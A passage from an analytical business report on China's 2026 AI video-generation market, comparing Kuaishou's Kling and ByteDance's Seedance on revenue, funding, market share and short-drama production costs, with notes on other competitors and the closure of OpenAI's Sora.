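Averages over months show that Kling's growth didn't protect Kuaishou's shareholders from losses, but they can't show how the shares reacted to either February launch. On 20 November alone, the shares fell 11.3% after the company reported a quarterly loss of 960 million yuan, according to Yicai's *Kuaishou Sinks as Chinese Video Platform Swings to USD144 Million Loss*. Seedance was at most a small part of the reason, because Kuaishou's advertising and livestreaming revenues, both far larger than Kling's, shrank that quarter.

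### Kling's revenue

The quarterly figures for 2025 come from 钛媒体's *可灵成不了Seedance*, and those for the first half of 2026 from Kuaishou's results:

| Quarter | Kling's revenue |
| --- | --- |
| Q1 2025 | 150 million yuan |
| Q2 2025 | 250 million yuan |
| Q3 2025 | 300 million yuan |
| Q4 2025 | 340 million yuan |
| Q1 2026 | Over 650 million yuan |
| Q2 2026 | Over 850 million yuan |
| Q3 2026 | About 850 million yuan (a broker's forecast) |

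Kling's quarterly revenue for 2025 adds up to 1.04 billion yuan, about 70% of it from abroad. Kuaishou began the year with a target of $60 million and raised its forecast to $140 million in November, according to *China’s Kuaishou Says Kling AI Video Generator to Earn Over USD140 Million* (Lv, 2025).

Kling's revenue grew fastest between December and March. It took in more than $20 million in December, a pace of $240 million a year. Kuaishou told investors that the annual pace passed $300 million in January and reached about $500 million in March. Kling 3.0 contributed to the growth, but the rise had started earlier with Motion Control, a December feature that makes a person in a photograph copy the movements in a video. In January the Kling app's daily revenue was about double December's, and in South Korea it rose thirteenfold, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower cited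 by 钛媒体.

Kling's revenue rose 31% from the first quarter to the second, reaching 850 million yuan (about $125 million). That is about $500 million a year, the same pace as in March. Monthly revenue therefore seems to have stopped growing in the spring, just as Volcano Engine opened Seedance 2.0 to all companies. This is an inference, since Kuaishou may calculate its annual pace differently from its accounting revenue.

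Kuaishou seems to have given no separate third-quarter figure for Kling. Brokers had expected revenue to stay flat, according to 象先志's *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏* (2026). Revenue at Vanchin, a Kuaishou platform that sells access to AI models in general, grew nearly 90% from the previous quarter, according to 第一财经. 象先志's article wrongly attributes that growth to Kling. Kuaishou's chief executive said that Kling's billings rose after the full release of Kling 4.0, according to 罗. That release came after the quarter ended, so any gain will appear in the fourth quarter.

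Kling also costs far more than it earns, losing 1.9 billion yuan in 2025. According to 罗, Kuaishou spent 1.53 billion yuan more on research in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier and attributed the rise mainly to Kling. The increase alone was well above Kling's revenue in any quarter so far.

### Kling becomes a separate company

On 11 May the press reported that Kuaishou wanted outside money and a separate stock market listing for Kling. Kuaishou responded a day later in its *Voluntary Announcement*, and on 2 July it announced a deal to raise up to $3 billion for Kling. The deal valued Kling at $15 billion before the investment and about $18 billion after it. Kling's valuation had fallen from $20 billion to $18 billion, but several commentators mistakenly described a further fall to $15 billion, which is the same deal's valuation without the new money.

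*估值180亿美元！快手可灵AI融资30亿美元，腾讯阿里等加持* (界面新闻, 2026) lists Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, state funds and entertainment companies among the investors. They completed the deal on 30 October, after paying in 19.8 billion yuan ($2.9 billion). The total stayed below the maximum because two investors did not pay their full share on time, according to *198亿到账！AI视频最大单笔融资诞生* (李, 2026).

Kuaishou holds 66.68% of Kling's shares and 52.45% of the votes, and still includes Kling's revenue and losses in its own accounts. Gai Kun, now Kling's chief executive, has 3.02% of the shares but 23.72% of the votes. At the deal's valuation, Alibaba's 1.38% is worth about $250 million, Tencent's 0.56% about $100 million and Baidu's 0.28% about $50 million. All three have their own long-video services, and 钛媒体 suspects that they also wanted to support a counterweight to ByteDance.

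The investors are partly protected if things go badly. If Kling has not listed by 30 October 2031, they can demand their money back with simple interest of 8% a year. After five years that comes to

19.8 × (1 + 5 × 0.08) ≈ 27.7 billion yuan

An investor with such a guarantee can accept a higher price than one who might lose everything, so $18 billion probably overstates what Kling's ordinary shares would sell for.

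Stock market investors seem to have been more sceptical. In July, Kling's $18 billion valuation was about 76% of Kuaishou's market value of nearly $24 billion, according to the business newspaper 每日经济新闻. Kuaishou's shares have since lost about half their value, leaving the company worth roughly $11 billion. At the $18 billion valuation, Kuaishou's stake in Kling would be worth $11.9 billion, more than the market value of the whole company, including its short-video app.

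In December 2026 Kling is still an unlisted subsidiary. Kuaishou has nine months from the final payment to move Kling's remaining operations into the new company, and 象先志 reports plans to apply for a Hong Kong listing in early 2027. Kling may have to apply with new managers, since in the week of the November results the press reported the departures of its head of commercial products and of the executive responsible for its underlying models.

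### What is known of Seedance's revenue

Three estimates of Seedance's revenue circulated by early July:

| Estimate | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- |
| Over 1 billion yuan a month | Unnamed people close to Volcano Engine, who spoke to 36Kr |
| Over 1 billion yuan in May 2026 | A research note by the broker Orient Securities |
| About 40 million yuan a day, or 1.2 billion a month | Tracking by 新腕儿, a trade outlet for short dramas |

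The revenue figures agree well, but they may not be independent, since the broker could have relied on the same insiders. It is also unclear whether they include subscriptions to Jimeng and CapCut or only Volcano Engine's sales.

The third estimate is the weakest because it conflicts with Kuaishou's accounts. 新腕儿 put Kling's revenue at 7 million yuan a day, or about 640 million a quarter, but Kuaishou (2026) reported more than 850 million. Counting only Chinese customers would not explain the gap, because they spent less than 3 million yuan a day if they still provided about 30% of Kling's revenue.

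ByteDance has also started to earn money by licensing the kind of AI clips that caused complaints about Seedance. In February, the director Stephen Chow's agent objected to AI clips of him. By the end of June, Chow was one of the first partners on a Volcano Engine platform that licenses film material and shares the proceeds. Users can remake scenes from *King of Comedy* and other films with approved templates. They were making more than 100,000 such clips a day, according to ByteDance figures in DoNews' *面对Seedance 2.5的野心，可灵如何选择应对？* (2026).

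### Did Seedance take 80% of the market?

The same DoNews column contains the most quoted market-share estimate, in which Seedance takes over 80% of daily spending, Kling about 14% and all other models the rest. It credits the numbers to a source called AI普瑞斯 but does not explain who that is, whose spending was counted, or whether foreign customers were included.

The estimate is probably not new evidence either, because it most likely comes from the same data as the 新腕儿 figures and has the same faults. If Kling's 7 million yuan a day is 14% of the market, the whole market is 50 million yuan a day, and Seedance's 40 million is exactly 80% of it. DoNews also published its column one day after 钛媒体 published the 新腕儿 figures.

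A rough alternative combines Kuaishou's accounts with the insiders' figure for Seedance. In the second quarter Kling earned about 283 million yuan a month and Seedance perhaps 1 billion. If Kling earned about 70% of its revenue abroad and Seedance between a third and a half, in line with its foreign share of requests, the two companies shared their combined sales as follows:

| Market | Seedance | Kling |
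| --- | --- | --- |
| Worldwide | 78% | 22% |
| China | 85–89% | 11–15% |
| Abroad | 63–72% | 28–37% |

Without the other models, the DoNews percentages become 85% for Seedance and 15% for Kling, which fits China better than the world. So the July estimate describes the Chinese market reasonably well but understates Kling's position elsewhere. Seedance appears to have been ahead even abroad, though that result depends heavily on treating requests as revenue.

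### What an episode of AI drama costs

AI short dramas are the main reason companies buy so much generated video. In the first ten months of 2026, producers released nearly 550,000 short dramas in China, more than 94% of them made with AI, according to official figures in 钛媒体's *Seedance 正杀死爱奇艺们*. A finished minute with realistic AI actors usually costs 800 to 1,000 yuan.

Take a drama of 80 episodes, each 75 seconds long. That is 100 minutes in total, and a typical budget is 80,000 yuan, or 1,000 yuan per episode, including wages. Suppose that the team generates five seconds of video for every second it keeps. One episode then needs 75 × 5 = 375 seconds:

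| Model | Price per second | Cost per episode | Share of budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seedance 2.0 at the March list price | 0.95 yuan | 356 yuan | 36% |
| Seedance 2.0 with the largest September discount | 0.52 yuan | 195 yuan | 20% |
| Seedance 2.5 in 720p, September | 1.36 yuan | 510 yuan | 51% |
| MiniMax H3, September | About 0.10 yuan | 38 yuan | 4% |

One studio founder limits computing to a third of the budget, because above that "there is no point in doing it" once the team has been paid. Seedance 2.0 at its list price slightly exceeds this limit, and Seedance 2.5 exceeds it by so much that few studios can afford to use it for a whole drama. A small subcontractor in Zhengzhou uses 2.5 for the shots that win contracts, such as a character's first close-up, and cheaper models for the rest, according to 钛媒体's *Seedance 2.5来了，但行业真的准备好了吗？* (2026). The subcontractor gets only about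 500 yuan a minute, so its budget for the same episode would be 625 yuan, and even discounted Seedance 2.0 would use almost a third of that.

The number of attempts matters most in this calculation. One 钛媒体 article claims that nine out of ten Seedance 2.0 clips are usable. But the makers of *Hell Grind* generated more than 16,000 clips for the film's first 22 minutes and used 253 shots, or about 63 clips per shot. Quick cuts hide many faults in cheap dramas, so five attempts is probably closer to ordinary practice than either figure.

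The example also provides a check on the estimates of Seedance's revenue. At 195 to 356 yuan per episode, computing for one drama costs roughly 16,000 to 28,000 yuan. If all 517,000 AI dramas cost that much, their producers spent 0.8 to 1.5 billion yuan a month on computing. Many dramas are shorter or cheaper, and not all use Seedance, but monthly sales of a billion yuan are plausible.

Advertising pays for much of this. Many of the dramas are free to watch with advertisements, and producers also buy advertisements to attract viewers. By the end of March, daily spending on promoting comic-style dramas on Kuaishou had peaked at over 20 million yuan. At that peak, Kuaishou made more than twice as much from promoting AI dramas as it made from Kling, its tool for making them, on an average day in the following quarter. Merchants also use generators to make their own advertisements. In March,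 AI-made clips accounted for 10% of spending on short-video advertising on Kuaishou.

### Why Seedance became cheaper

In the spring ByteDance gave no discounts, even to customers with contracts worth 10 million yuan a year. By September its salespeople were offering discounts unprompted. A reseller quoted up to 45% off Seedance 2.0 and up to 12% off the new Seedance 2.5, according to 钛媒体's *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价*. The 12% discount was for companies that spend close to 1 million yuan a month.

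The reseller blamed H3, which MiniMax released on 31 July and soon made available to download. A studio that runs H3 on its own computers pays for the equipment once and then little more than electricity. A person close to ByteDance estimated that H3 had taken about 20% of customers, mostly small ones, and said that Seedance's revenue had started to fall. Advertisers and cartoon makers, who don't need lifelike actors, were the first to leave.

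H3 can't fully replace Seedance. One director estimated that it handles complex story scenes 70% as well. A drama company spent 150,000 yuan on equipment to run H3, but went back to buying Seedance after finding that a single video could take nearly two hours, including corrections. At the discounted price, 150,000 yuan would pay for the video in about ten dramas like the one above. Owning the equipment is therefore worthwhile for a studio that makes dozens of dramas and isn't in a hurry.

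The other reason for the cuts is that dramas became less profitable. When every studio can produce more, viewers don't watch proportionally more and advertisers don't pay more. Only about 2% of Chinese short dramas become hits. Producers turned to selling abroad, but supply soon caught up there too. One team made five dramas for foreign viewers, several of which reached 20 to 30 million views within two weeks, yet together they earned less than 200,000 yuan. Making them at ordinary Chinese costs would have taken 250,000 to 400,000 yuan. By September, studios were laying people off. While they were expanding, they had cared more about quality and speed than about a few tenths of a yuan per second, but that changed once they needed to save money.

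H3's release better explains the timing of the discounts, since they appeared within weeks of it. But a cheap rival would probably have done less damage in the spring, when drama producers could still sell almost anything they made.

### The other Chinese competitors

The July estimate leaves at most about 6% of spending for all models other than Seedance and Kling. Given how H3 did in the following weeks, that share has probably grown. The main Chinese competitors differ in what they are trying to sell:

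| Company | Video model or tool | Approach | Standing in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Wan and HappyHorse | Video as one service among many in its cloud | Both models near the top of public rankings |
| MiniMax | Hailuo and H3 | Low prices and a downloadable model | First among Chinese models in SuperCLUE's October test |
| ShengShu | Vidu | Videos built from reference pictures | Supported 13 of 22 tasks in ByteDance's April comparison |
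| Aishi | PixVerse | Ready-made effects for phone users | No comparable sales figures |
| Tencent | WorkRally | Tools that let AI agents carry out the steps of making a drama | Also a small shareholder in Kling |

Of these companies, Alibaba has the most resources. It doesn't need Wan to earn much by itself, because a customer who comes for video may also pay for storage, computing and other models. In July, 每日经济新闻 named Alibaba's HappyHorse, Seedance and Kling as China's three leading video models. Alibaba has also invested in Kling, so it stands to gain from a direct rival's success.

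MiniMax has had the clearest effect on prices, though it earns little from people who download H3. In September, H3 could generate clips of up to 15 seconds, half the maximum for Seedance 2.5.

Several of these companies now also build workbenches, programs in which a studio plans, generates and edits a whole film. MiniMax's workbench offers competitors' models, including Seedance. A workbench can automatically send a difficult close-up to Seedance and a simple background to H3. If studios get used to this, the workbench's owner will decide which model gets the work, which would threaten both Kling and Seedance. ByteDance and Kuaishou are both developing their own workbenches.

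### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora, the best-known American competitor. It closed the app on 26 April and ended developer access on 24 September. OpenAI gave no specific reason.

Cost is the most common explanation, but DoNews puts it at $15 million a day, while another widely repeated figure is $1 million. The Sora app had about a million users at its peak and later fewer than half as many. At the peak, $15 million a day would be $15 per user, enough for more than 100 seconds of video at Seedance's March price, while $1 per user would pay for about seven seconds. The lower figure is easier to believe, at least as a long-run average. Sora lost money either way, since DoNews puts the app's total revenue at about $1.4 million.

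Press reports also mentioned a shortage of computing power and OpenAI's decision to concentrate on products for businesses. These explanations are compatible, because chips generating free videos can't serve paying companies at the same time. Users were also losing interest. Downloads fell by 32% in December and by another 45% in January, according to DoNews, and only 1% of users were still active after 30 days.

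Competition from China came too late to be the main cause of Sora's failure. Sora's decline was well under way when Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 appeared in February 2026, though they may have made it harder for OpenAI to justify spending more on a recovery. Sora's failure is a warning about consumer apps in particular, because the app drew many curious visitors but few people who needed video for their work.

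### Did Seedance displace Kling?

Professionals who could choose freely often moved to Seedance. Jim, a director of AI short films in Los Angeles, liked Kling's fight scenes in 2025 but told 钛媒体 that Seedance 2.0 had solved problems with characters, cuts and lip movements that used to need a lot of repair. Seedance was by far the most used model on CrePal.ai, a foreign service that offers several. Google's Veo 3.1 came second, mainly because it was cheap. CrePal.ai's founder said customers asked for Seedance by name. These accounts are consistent with the end of Kling's growth in the spring.

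Kling's revenue did not fall, and in the second quarter it was more than three times as high as a year earlier. By June 2026 Kling had 100 million users and nearly 50,000 business customers, both about two-thirds more than at the end of 2025, according to company figures reported by 界面新闻. Kuaishou also says Kling has been used for professional work, including hundreds of shots for the American series *House of David*. DoNews found Kling's skin and lighting better than Seedance 2.5's at 1080p, at a lower price, but Kling was worse at lip sync and sometimes turned one character into two.

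Foreign customers are important to this argument, but it isn't clear who they are. A person close to Kling told 钛媒体 that they are mainly professionals, while the same article argues that Kling's real advantage abroad is among ordinary phone users who want to make a pet dance or animate a graduation photo. In the first quarter, Kling's app earned more than any other AI image or video app worldwide, excluding website sales. Phone users are a less secure source of income because they easily switch to the next popular effect. The advertising cost of gaining one has also risen from under $10 to about $50 within a year.

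Considering the Chinese drama market separately makes the two readings easier to reconcile. Realistic AI dramas became a mass product only after February, and Seedance took nearly all of that new business. Kling had earned most of its money elsewhere. It lost some studios that had used it in 2025, but its steady total revenue suggests that other customers replaced them. "Displaced" is therefore accurate for Chinese drama studios but too strong for Kling's business as a whole.

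It is not yet clear whether that business is viable. At its 2025 rate of loss, Kling's new funding would last about ten years, but Kuaishou's spending on it has risen steeply since then. Foreign revenue of perhaps $350 million a year is substantial for a company that sold its first subscriptions in 2024, but small for one that has to keep up with ByteDance's models and list at a valuation above $18 billion. If Kling applies for its listing in early 2027 as planned, the prospectus should show how much of its revenue comes from professionals and whether they remained customers.
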